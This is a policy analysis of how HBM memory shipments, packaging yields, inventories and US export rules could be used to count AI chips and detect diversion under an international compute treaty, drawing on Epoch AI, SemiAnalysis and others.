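The model starts with the number of chips. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. It estimates Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and relies mainly on a disclosure by Amazon for the Trainium2. It then assigns each chip's memory to the quarter in which packaging probably took place, and adds chips and components that the designers had not yet sold. Finally, Epoch AI estimates spending on HBM:

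> HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

It converts that spending into a share of world supply using Micron's figures for the total HBM market each year. It estimates the market's size in a single quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World HBM market | $18 billion | $35 billion |
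| Share used by the four designers | About 66% | About 90% |
| Share used by Nvidia | 45.6% | 69.3% |
| Value of HBM used by Nvidia | About $8.4 billion | About $24.3 billion |

The model assigns any supply the four designers did not use to a category called "Other", which is similar to the unexplained stacks in the balance. In the last quarter of 2024, this category rose to 36% of supply, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM before US restrictions took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks to China in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. In the next quarter, "Other" fell to 15%, or about $940 million.

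This is encouraging because even a rough balance can detect a very large movement of memory. But Epoch AI already had reports of the Chinese purchases to help it interpret the increase. Without them, it would have been hard to know whether the memory had gone to China, to smaller chip designers or into a warehouse. Any errors in the model also end up in this category.

Small differences in the estimates of each chip designer's share of HBM can add up to a large difference in the share left over. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that Nvidia used 68% of HBM by value in 2025, AMD 10%, Google 9% and Amazon 8%. Epoch AI's figures are 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%. TrendForce's estimates leave 5% of the market unaccounted for and Epoch AI's leave 10%, a difference worth $1.75 billion.

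Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. In about 5% of those runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world supplied. The results for single quarters are less reliable because they depend more on assumptions about timing and inventory.

#### Errors in the outside estimate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, which provides one check on the chip numbers. Epoch AI's model had produced an estimate of 2.54 million, about 15% lower. Its price estimates may have been slightly too high, or it may have assigned too much revenue to the older Hopper chips. An error of this size is acceptable in a study of the industry, but the difference of 460,000 chips is more than 200 times the 2,080 chips in the worked example.

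Inventory is another large source of error. Nvidia's accounts listed $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026 but did not list HBM separately. Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory was for AI GPUs and that HBM made up 30–70% of the GPU raw materials. These ranges imply between $0.8 billion and $2.1 billion of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte and 36 gigabytes per stack, as in the B300, that would be 1.5 million to 3.9 million stacks.

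Nvidia also had $8.8 billion of unfinished products. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished AI chips already contained HBM, with a range of 55–82%. It assumed 50% in an earlier version of the estimate. Google's and Amazon's accounts do not show their stocks of HBM, so Epoch AI could not use them for either version.

#### Why the estimate is in dollars

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because Micron and the analysts report the market's size in dollars. No memory maker publishes a regular count of stacks.

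Price differences make it difficult to convert spending on HBM into a number of stacks. Epoch AI reports that HBM generally costs $10–20 per gigabyte, and notes in its work on chip costs that component prices can vary with the contract, the supplier and the date. If buyers had spent the whole $35 billion in 2025 on 36-gigabyte stacks, they would have received about 97 million at the lower price or 49 million at the higher one. They also bought smaller stacks, which makes the number even less certain.

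### What company records would replace

The companies' own records could replace nearly all of these estimates with counts.

| Figure | Outside estimate | Record that could replace it | Main holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks shipped | Value of the HBM market | Delivery notes and return records | Memory makers |
| Working chips | Mostly revenue divided by price | Final test logs | Packaging sites and chip designers |
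| Stacks per chip | Public specifications | Parts list for each model | Chip designers |
| Packaging yield | 95–99% for CoWoS-S | Counts of packages started, passed and scrapped | Packaging sites |
| Inventory | Assumed shares of dollar balances | Stocktakes by part number | Packaging sites, chip designers and their partners |
| Lag | About eight weeks | Dates of arrival and completion | Packaging sites |

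With these records, an inspector would no longer need to know the price of HBM, Nvidia's revenue from each chip or Samsung's share of the market. Most of the error in Epoch AI's model comes from such figures. The inspector would still have to deal with clerical mistakes, unrecorded losses and fraud.

The memory makers' records would supply only the first row of the table. If a treaty required declarations from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron but not from TSMC and the chip designers, inspectors would learn roughly how many chips the world could have made. They could not tell whether a gap between that number and the number of chips declared came from scrap, inventory or a secret cluster.

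The first row is still the most useful place to start, because the memory maker and the packaging site both count the same stacks. A site that wanted to hide 100,000 of them by leaving them out of its receipts would also need the memory maker to falsify its delivery notes. Otherwise, it would have to explain the stacks as scrap, inventory or finished chips.

### From memory to computing power

Even a perfect count of memory would not show how much computing power the chips have. The table below compares the published specifications of five Nvidia chips. Speed is in teraFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second, using FP8, a common format that stores each number in 8 bits.

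| Chip | Memory (GB) | FP8 speed (teraFLOPS) | TeraFLOPS per GB | H100 equivalents from 1 million GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1,979 | 24.7 | 12,500 |
| H200 | 141 | 1,979 | 14.0 | 7,100 |
| H20 | 96 | 296 | 3.1 | 1,600 |
| B300 | 288 | 5,000 | 17.4 | 8,800 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 288 | 17,500 | 60.8 | 30,700 |

The same million gigabytes of HBM could therefore go into chips with as much total computing power as 1,600 H100s or as 30,700, depending on the type of chip. An inspector who knew only the amount of memory could misjudge the computing power by a factor of almost 20.

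The H20 is so far below the others because Nvidia designed it to comply with US export limits on processing speed. It has the same basic design as the H100, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reported that only 78 of the 144 processor blocks in the full design were active. According to the specifications in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, it has 20% more memory than the H100 and about 15% of the speed.

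Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but 76% more memory, which makes it better at running large models. A treaty that measured computing power in gigabytes of memory would count one H200 as about 1.8 H100s.

Counting stacks would reduce some of these differences but not remove them. Each stack corresponds to about 396 teraFLOPS on the H100, 330 on the H200 and 625 on the B300.

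#### Choosing a measure of speed

A cluster's declared computing power also depends on which published chip speed is used. Nvidia's product page gives the H100 an FP8 speed of 3,958 teraFLOPS, which assumes that the chip can skip part of the work because at least two of every four numbers in a block are zero. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the "dense" speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS, which does not assume this and is the figure in the table. If one country declared its chips at the higher speed and another at the lower, the first country's clusters would look twice as powerful as identical clusters in the second.

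A chip's measured speed also depends on the number format. The B300 runs at 5,000 teraFLOPS in FP8 but at 15,000 in FP4, which uses 4 bits per number and is less precise. Hopper chips cannot calculate in FP4. At the end of 2025, IFP considered FP8 the fairer basis for comparison because leading AI companies used it more often, and most training probably did not yet use FP4. A treaty might have to revise its measure as companies changed formats.

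This choice makes a large difference for Rubin. The server maker Gigabyte lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips with 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, 1,260 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 288 petaFLOPS in FP16, the 16-bit format. Per gigabyte of memory, a Rubin chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in FP8 but only 12% faster in FP16.

The ratio of speed to memory also changes over time. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size took more than three years to double. At those rates, computing power per gigabyte would double about every two and a half years.

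The trend is too uneven to give a conversion factor for any particular year. FP8 speed per gigabyte of memory fell by about 30% between the H100 and the B300, then more than tripled with Rubin.

#### Why declarations need the chip model

Because the conversion varies so much, companies would have to declare which chips they had made as well as how many. A count alone can mislead inspectors even when one company designed all the chips. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling over the same period, because a larger share of them were newer models.

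Nvidia's financial reports combine the H100 and H200, so outsiders can't easily tell how much memory the company used. Epoch AI estimated the mix from six pieces of public evidence, such as Nvidia's delivery of the first H200 to OpenAI in March 2024 and later reports about production. It estimated that the H200's share of Hopper shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% by the first quarter of 2025. A declaration that listed the two models separately would make such an estimate unnecessary.

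Inspectors could not always rely on public documents for the missing details. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a user wanted to buy an H20 system but could not find an official data sheet. The reply suggested contacting Nvidia's sales team.

For each chip model, a useful declaration would include the number of working chips, the number and capacity of the stacks in each, and the dense speed in an agreed number format. The memory makers' qualification files could help confirm which memory belonged to which chip. Inspectors could also run a standard test on a few chips to check that they were no faster than the designer had declared.

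The one-point yield error in the worked example would matter more for some chip models than others. The nearly 11,000 extra chips would have the computing power of about 27,700 H100s if they were B300s, or around 97,000 if they were Rubins.

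## Which memory and AI chips would the records miss?

An inspector who relied on the shipment records of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would miss memory these companies sold before the treaty began, memory made by other companies, and AI chips that use a different kind of memory. The inspector could also lose track of memory stacks that were passed on to someone else after a recorded sale.

All of these gaps apply to Huawei's AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei would make about 1.5 million Ascends that year, and broke down the total by the source of the chips' memory.

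| Memory in the chips | Ascend chips made in 2026 | What the three makers' 2026 records would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM | 750,000 | Nothing |
| HBM stockpiled in 2024, stretched by HBM diverted in 2025 | 430,000 | Nothing, because the sales were earlier |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 | Nothing |
| HBM diverted in 2026 | 80,000 | A sale to a different buyer |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans, but Epoch AI calls the precise mix uncertain.

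These chips are slow by current standards. Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. Leaving them out would therefore understate the two companies' total by less than 4%. That would be a serious error for a treaty, though it might be acceptable in an industry survey, because 880,000 H100s is 55,000 times the largest undeclared cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft would allow, and all the missing chips come from one company.

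### Memory sold before a treaty begins

Buyers can stockpile a lot of memory when they know a restriction is coming, as Chinese companies did in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced limits on HBM sales to China on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung had memory to sell because it had won few orders for Western AI chips.

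*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between those two dates. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. The buyers had been preparing for more than a month, because the US government had been signalling the restrictions for nine months, according to Grunewald and Akula.

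The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip in 2025, uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if no packages failed. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei, which would reduce the number to 1.3 million. Grunewald and Akula use 70% for Chinese production, which would reduce it to about 1.14 million.

The published estimates agree on the December figure but differ on how much of the stockpile came from Samsung.

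| Estimate | Samsung, before December | Samsung, December | Samsung, total | All suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 4.4 million | 7 million | 11.4 million | 13 million |
| Grunewald and Akula | 6 million | 7 million | 13 million | Not given |
| Epoch AI | Not given | 7 million | Not given | About 13 million |

SemiAnalysis published its figures first and the others may have drawn on them, so the agreement between them is only weak evidence that they are right. The two totals for Samsung differ by 1.6 million stacks, enough for 200,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Samsung could determine the actual total by adding up its delivery notes.

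#### What Samsung's records would have shown

Samsung's staff could presumably see the surge as it happened. If the shipments were spread evenly over the month, about 240,000 stacks left for China each day. A weekly report would have shown about 1.7 million stacks in the first week, more than a third of all those Samsung sold directly to China outside that month.

An inspector who received reports less often would have learned of the shipments too late. Scher and colleagues' draft would require reports on chip clusters every 90 days. If Samsung had reported its shipments on that schedule and had filed on 1 December 2024, its next report would have been due on 1 March 2025, two months after the last stacks left.

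The records would also have been a poor guide to who the memory was for. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung's Chinese customers passed their stock on to Huawei. The sales ledger would have listed those customers rather than Huawei, and an inspector would have had to work out that they were buying far more HBM than their own products needed.

#### How much was left a year later

Epoch AI's estimate of the remaining stockpile is a small stack balance. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, then subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. In 16-gigabyte stacks, the size Epoch AI assumes, the calculation looks like this:

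| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (4 stacks each, 80% yield) | −1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs (8 stacks each, 80% yield) | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

At the same yield, 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks some of the 2025 chips used diverted HBM, which left part of the stockpile unused.

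This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If Huawei received 90% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for 410,000 chips. If its packaging yield was 70%, it would have had enough for only 150,000. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last into 2026.

#### Counting old stock

A treaty could replace these assumptions with a count. Governments would declare all the loose HBM in their countries when they join, and inspectors would count it. Inspectors would use the memory makers' past sales to estimate how much to look for. Scher and colleagues' draft already provides for collecting some companies' past sales records, and negotiators could add the memory makers to those companies.

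The records would have to begin before the negotiations became public. Treaty talks could easily last longer than the nine months of warning in 2024, which would give buyers more time to stockpile. Backdating the requirement would include those purchases in the opening count, though it would not prevent them. Negotiators could also ask the memory makers for weekly shipment figures during the talks.

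Stockpiling on the 2024 scale would be harder now, because all three makers are short of HBM, whereas Samsung had unsold stock then. Anyone who wanted millions of extra stacks would have to take them from Nvidia or another large customer, which would probably notice.

Stockpiled memory also becomes less useful as AI chips advance. Most of the HBM that Samsung sold to China in 2024 was HBM2E, which predates HBM3, HBM3E and today's HBM4. Epoch AI concludes that these stacks don't fit the newest HBM-based Ascend, the 950DT, which needs faster memory and at least 24 gigabytes per stack. Huawei can still use them in 910Cs. A stockpile would therefore matter most in a treaty's first two or three years.

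A count of loose HBM would miss the much larger quantity already inside finished chips. Past memory sales could help check how many chips exist, but inspectors would have to find those chips through designers' sales records and owners' declarations.

### Memory diverted after a recorded sale

Samsung's records can prove that a customer received a batch of stacks, but not that the customer used them. Several reports suggest that some customers did not use the stacks they received.

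Patel and colleagues, like Grunewald and Akula, describe restricted HBM reaching China in late 2024 and early 2025 through intermediaries and inside other products. Patel and colleagues believed that publicity had ended one such trade, since the revenues of the companies involved had returned to normal, but warned that there could be others. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (October 2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly seeking HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the usual price. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (November 2026) described a trade that continued despite the controls.

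Nobody outside the trade knows how large it is. Epoch AI gives the most specific estimate, 80,000 Ascend chips in 2026, but calls it "highly speculative". Those chips would contain 320,000 HBM stacks, worth around $115 million at $15 per gigabyte, or about 0.3% of the world HBM market in 2025.

An inspector would probably miss such a small quantity in a worldwide stack balance, because a small error in packaging yield could hide it. A balance for each buyer would work better. If a company had bought 320,000 stacks and could not account for them as chips, scrap or unused memory, the inspector would have reason to ask where they went.

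Very large diversions would be much easier to see. Epoch AI considers a case, which it calls implausible, where Huawei obtains ten times as much diverted HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. The diverted memory would cost over $40 billion, more than the world spent on HBM in 2025, and Huawei's output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

A treaty could track stacks after the first sale by requiring every company that holds loose HBM, including distributors, to declare it and report any resale. Most honest sales should be easy to check because the stacks go straight to a packaging site, which can confirm they arrived. A buyer with no packaging contract would need to explain why it wanted HBM. This would put more scrutiny on small, unfamiliar customers.

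Inspectors could also take apart an AI chip and try to trace its memory. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. A teardown like this identifies who made the memory but not how it reached the chip's maker. If the memory stack carries a readable batch or serial number that the manufacturer can match to a sale, inspectors could start with that buyer.

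Employees may know about a diversion long before an auditor does. Grunewald and Akula recommend that the United States let people report HBM smuggling anonymously and pay them rewards funded by the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in April 2025, proposes such a programme for export violations. A treaty could include a similar programme, though employees would risk much more by reporting a government than by reporting a distributor.

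The problem may also be smaller under a treaty than today's trade in diverted HBM suggests. Chinese companies pay high prices for diverted HBM because they cannot buy the restricted kinds openly. If a treaty allowed them to buy declared memory for declared chips, many would have little reason to use unofficial channels, and the remaining unofficial sales would be more suspicious. That would not happen if the United States kept its export controls alongside the treaty.

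### Memory from Chinese manufacturers

The three large makers' records don't cover HBM from China. The main Chinese producer is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which ranked fourth in the world by DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with a 10% share, according to figures Reuters cites. CXMT was still new to HBM, and forecasters disagreed widely about how much HBM it and smaller companies such as XMC would make in 2026.

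| Forecast | Producers | HBM in 2026 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | CXMT | About 2 million stacks | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | All Chinese makers | About 7 million "dies" | About 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | CXMT and XMC, Huawei's share only | At least 960,000 stacks | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs |

Grunewald and Akula seem to use "dies" to mean stacks. They assume eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70%, so 7 million stacks would make about 610,000 chips, which matches their figure. Seven million individual DRAM dies, stacked eight high, would make fewer than 80,000 chips.

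The chip numbers in the table are not directly comparable, because a 950DT has only four stacks. The 960,000 stacks in Epoch AI's row are the memory in finished chips, with no allowance for packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, so total Chinese production would be somewhat higher.

#### What CXMT has produced so far

Evidence from the second half of 2026 points to lower output than any of these forecasts. At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, an early stage in which a company makes a product before fully proving the process. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and might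 use it in commercial products from 2027.

On 28 October, Reuters' sources said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the chips performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. Four weeks later, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. CXMT may have started limited production since then.

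These reports make Grunewald and Akula's figure of 7 million look far too high and cast doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished AI chip, so the wafers for chips finished in December would have to start by July. But CXMT was making only small quantities of HBM3E at the end of August. It could have been producing more HBM3, which Epoch AI thinks the 950DT could also use, but that would make Downing's description hard to explain.

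Downing reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. The 950DT's memory has a Huawei brand name, but another company may well make it. An inspector would have to find out which company kept the production records before auditing those stacks.

#### A gap that will grow

CXMT plans to expand quickly. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis estimates that the company's HBM production will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. On Epoch AI's median estimate, Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories could supply to Huawei, and the ratio would fall to 11 by 2028.

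A treaty that counted only the three large makers' stacks would therefore miss a larger share of stacks each year. The missing share of computing power would grow more slowly, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support Ascend chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese production, the figure is 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030.

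The obvious remedy is for China to join the treaty and for its memory makers to file the same declarations as the other three. Inspectors would still face problems in China that they would not have in Korea.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their own DRAM dies and stack them. Patel and colleagues report that in China, packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building the capacity to stack dies from CXMT's wafers. CXMT might know how many wafers it sent out but not how many good stacks the packagers made from them. A treaty would therefore need declarations from both CXMT and the packagers, which would take more work but give inspectors two sets of figures to compare.

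Huawei poses the opposite problem because it wants to own the whole process, including logic, memory and packaging. If it made the memory, packaged it and designed the chip, it alone would supply every figure in the stack balance, and inspectors would have to rely more on cameras, stocktakes and their own counts.

CXMT's low yield would also make its declarations harder to check. A maker that achieved a 30% yield but declared 20% would have 50% more good stacks than it reported. Inspectors could reduce this risk by counting rejected stacks, as they would count failed packages, but at such yields they would have to count two to four rejects for every good stack.

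If China stayed outside the treaty, the other members would have only estimates like Epoch AI's, teardowns, and their own intelligence. Those estimates could be rough, since forecasts for 2026 range from about 1 million stacks to 7 million.

### AI chips without HBM

Half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate probably contain no HBM. These chips, the Ascend 950PR, have 128 gigabytes of a custom memory that Epoch AI thinks is close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's low memory speed and from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI says the memory could also be a hybrid of the two.

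Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which an AI model reads a prompt before answering it. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than writing the answer. The older 910C has the same amount of memory but can move data in and out of it twice as fast. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR and GDDR (the memory in most gaming cards) unsuitable for training the leading language models with modern reinforcement learning or running them on a large scale.

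That makes the 950PR a weaker substitute for an HBM chip, but it would still matter under a treaty that measures arithmetic speed. It has the same processor die as the 950DT, which is about half as fast as an H100 in FP8, so 32 950PRs would reach the 16-H100 limit on paper. The 750,000 chips would equal about 380,000 H100s, more than two-fifths of Huawei's total for the year. Nvidia also sells a chip of this kind, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which uses GDDR and has similar speed and memory bandwidth.

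Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include more chips like the 950PR. Epoch AI notes that those plans could change if the HBM shortage became severe enough, or if new AI methods needed less memory traffic. A strict cap on HBM might also change them, by encouraging designers to switch to memory that isn't counted.

Extending the count to LPDDR would not help much, because most LPDDR goes into ordinary devices. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips that use it through the factories that make their logic dies and the designers' final test logs. A treaty should also define AI chips by their computing speed, so that a designer could not avoid the rules by changing the memory.

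### Undeclared HBM production

A memory maker could also run an undeclared HBM line. The declared records could leave out the whole line and still be consistent with each other. No one can quantify this gap, since no company has to declare its lines today.

A hidden line might draw its wafers from an ordinary DRAM factory. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 8.6% of CXMT's DRAM wafers would go to HBM in 2026. If CXMT secretly moved another 1% of its DRAM wafers to HBM, it could raise its HBM output by about 12%. Inspectors would therefore want an account of every DRAM wafer at a plant, including those for phones and PCs.

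Equipment makers' sales records could also point inspectors to a plant with more capacity to stack DRAM into HBM than its declared output would need. Stacking requires machines to make the vertical connections, thin the wafers and bond the dies. Epoch AI lists three or fewer suppliers for most of these steps, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

Those records would also have gaps. CXMT bought several years' worth of equipment in 2024, when it feared new restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers are developing replacements for foreign machines. One of them, Naura, unveiled a die-bonding machine in March 2026. Inspectors would need Naura's sales records too, and would have to visit plants to see which machines were running.

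## What HBM reporting does US law already require, and what more could it compel?

US law requires a count of HBM stacks only when a company uses a licence exemption to send older memory to certain packaging sites in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It requires no such count for the much larger shipments to TSMC in Taiwan. The US government could probably demand far more, especially from Micron, but it would need a new law before it could safely give an individual company's records to an international inspector.

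### How a US rule reaches Korean memory

The HBM controls come from BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese buyers rushed to buy HBM in December 2024 before the rule took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. They also need one to send it anywhere else if they know it is for a company headquartered in one of those places. BIS presumes it will approve sales to foreign-owned companies operating in China and refuse the rest.

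The rule identifies HBM by its memory bandwidth density, which is the speed at which a stack moves data divided by the area it covers. The controls apply above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Recent stacks measure roughly 11 mm on each side, so they would exceed this threshold at about 240 gigabytes per second. An HBM3 stack moves about 800 gigabytes per second. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

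BIS chose density because chip designers could get around a limit on speed alone by using more, smaller stacks. The definition also covers any DRAM this fast, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer could not escape the controls by renaming its memory.

Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM mostly in Korea, but US export law covers it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose key equipment depends on them. BIS concluded from supply chain data that such equipment is common in chip factories. Applied Materials and Lam Research, for example, supply machines for several steps in making HBM.

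The United States has claimed authority under its export law over nearly all the world's HBM, but it restricts only a small part of the trade. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An HBM stack made in Korea and sent to TSMC can therefore be subject to US rules, but SK Hynix needs no licence to send it because Taiwan is not in Country Group D:5.

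### License Exception HBM, step by step

BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets the conditions under which some companies can send HBM to China without applying for a licence. In a hypothetical case, Samsung sells 100,000 older stacks to a European company that designs networking chips and has them packaged in China.

1. **The seller.** Samsung must have its headquarters in the United States or a country in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea. It must not have a parent company based in Macau or a D:5 country. All three large memory makers pass this test.
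2. **The memory.** The stacks must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. At 11 mm on each side, that allows about 400 gigabytes per second, or half the speed of HBM3.
3. **The buyer.** The European designer must buy the stacks directly from Samsung. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
4. **The delivery.** Samsung must ship the stacks straight to the packaging site. The only middlemen allowed are freight forwarders and customs agents working for that site. The site cannot be at a plant in China that makes advanced chips.
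5. **The check after packaging.** This depends on who owns the site, as explained below.

If the packaging company is headquartered in the United States or a partner country (including Taiwan, which is on a second list, A:6), it must confirm in writing to the producer of the chips that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. BIS can ask for a copy. The finished chips must be too weak to count as controlled AI chips, unless a temporary general licence covers the work. In 2024, BIS set that licence to expire for HBM on 31 December 2026.

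The check is stricter if the packaging company is Chinese. The company must send the finished chips back to Samsung, which counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it sent. Samsung can forward the chips to the designer only after this check. The chips must also be below the AI chip limits, with no exception for the temporary licence.

A difference of more than 1% raises what BIS calls a red flag. If Samsung sent 100,000 stacks and got back chips containing 98,500, it would have to hold the finished chips and stop further HBM shipments to both the designer and the packaging site until it had an explanation. If it could not find one, it would have to report to BIS within 60 days of identifying the difference. The report must give:

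- the date of shipment
- the quantities sent and returned
- the consignee or chip designer
- the packaging site's name and address
- the end use
- what the company has done, or plans to do, to resolve the problem

### How close is this to a treaty system?

US law already requires a small-scale stack balance through the count of returned chips. A memory maker has to compare its own shipments with the memory in finished chips, keep the result, and stop trading if the numbers don't match. Treaty negotiators therefore wouldn't have to prove that such a comparison is possible in principle, and they could reuse the list of facts in the report.

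The comparison does not account for stacks lost in failed packages. At a 96% packaging yield, 100,000 stacks would produce working chips containing only 96,000, and the missing 4,000 would raise a red flag even if none had been diverted. The site could also send back its failed packages, but the exception does not require this or specify how to count them.

Samsung could resolve that red flag by accepting the packaging site's account of its losses. BIS would then receive no report, because exporters must report only the differences they fail to explain. Under a treaty, an inspector would want to count the scrap before anyone accepted that account.

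The 1% threshold would also be too loose for a treaty. In the earlier worked example, 1% of shipments is 84,000 stacks, enough for 10,500 chips before packaging losses, and the unexplained 0.2% would not have raised a red flag. The exception does not require the exporter to add up small differences over time, so a site could lose 0.9% of every consignment indefinitely without raising one.

The exception sets no deadline for the count, because the 60 days start only when the exporter identifies a difference. It also requires no count from American, Korean or Taiwanese packaging companies, which need only confirm that they packaged the memory and sent it on. That is reasonable for export control, where BIS is worried about Chinese buyers, but a treaty inspector would need numbers from every company.

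The largest gap is that the exception excludes HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4, the memory in current AI chips, and applies only to deliveries in a few countries. If Nvidia orders 120,000 stacks of HBM4 for packaging in Taiwan, nobody has to file a stack balance with BIS.

Exporters can also get around the HBM controls by shipping the memory inside finished chips. Once HBM is packaged with a processor, BIS applies the rules for the finished chip instead of those for HBM. A chip with a weak processor may therefore need no licence, or may qualify for an easier one, even if its HBM is worth more than the rest of the chip. BIS argued in 2024 that the finished-chip rules were sufficient, but they did not prevent the trade in removable memory that Patel and colleagues described.

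#### Has anyone used it?

There is little public evidence that companies use the exception. BIS forecast about ten notifications a year when it created the exception, but it does not appear to have published the number of reports it has received.

The silence is weak evidence, because the law keeps such reports confidential and a company that resolves its red flags has nothing to report. The exception was still in force in December 2025, when BIS's *Part 740* listed it among those available for advanced chips. But demand for it is probably low, because it covers old memory for chips too weak to be controlled, while all three makers are short of capacity for the newest HBM. Negotiators could cite it as a legal precedent, but not as a system that has caught a diversion.

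### Reports from foundries and packagers

In January 2025, BIS wrote separate rules for companies that make and package logic dies, to prevent Chinese companies from ordering AI chips from foreign factories under other names. The rules apply to "front-end fabricators", such as TSMC and Samsung's foundry business, and to companies that package and test chips for others.

These companies must start from the assumption that any advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip that needs a licence. Until November 2026, they could overcome this presumption in three ways, as 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains:

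- The designer had US approval or authorisation.
- The fabricator verified the chip itself.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies verified that the finished chip was below a limit on transistors, normally 30 billion.

The fabricators must also file reports, but only on some customers. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes extra customer checks and reports for fabricators that serve "authorized" designers. This is a provisional status for companies that BIS has not yet approved. The reports are quarterly, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Since 13 April 2026, a designer loses authorized status 180 days after it applies for full approval.

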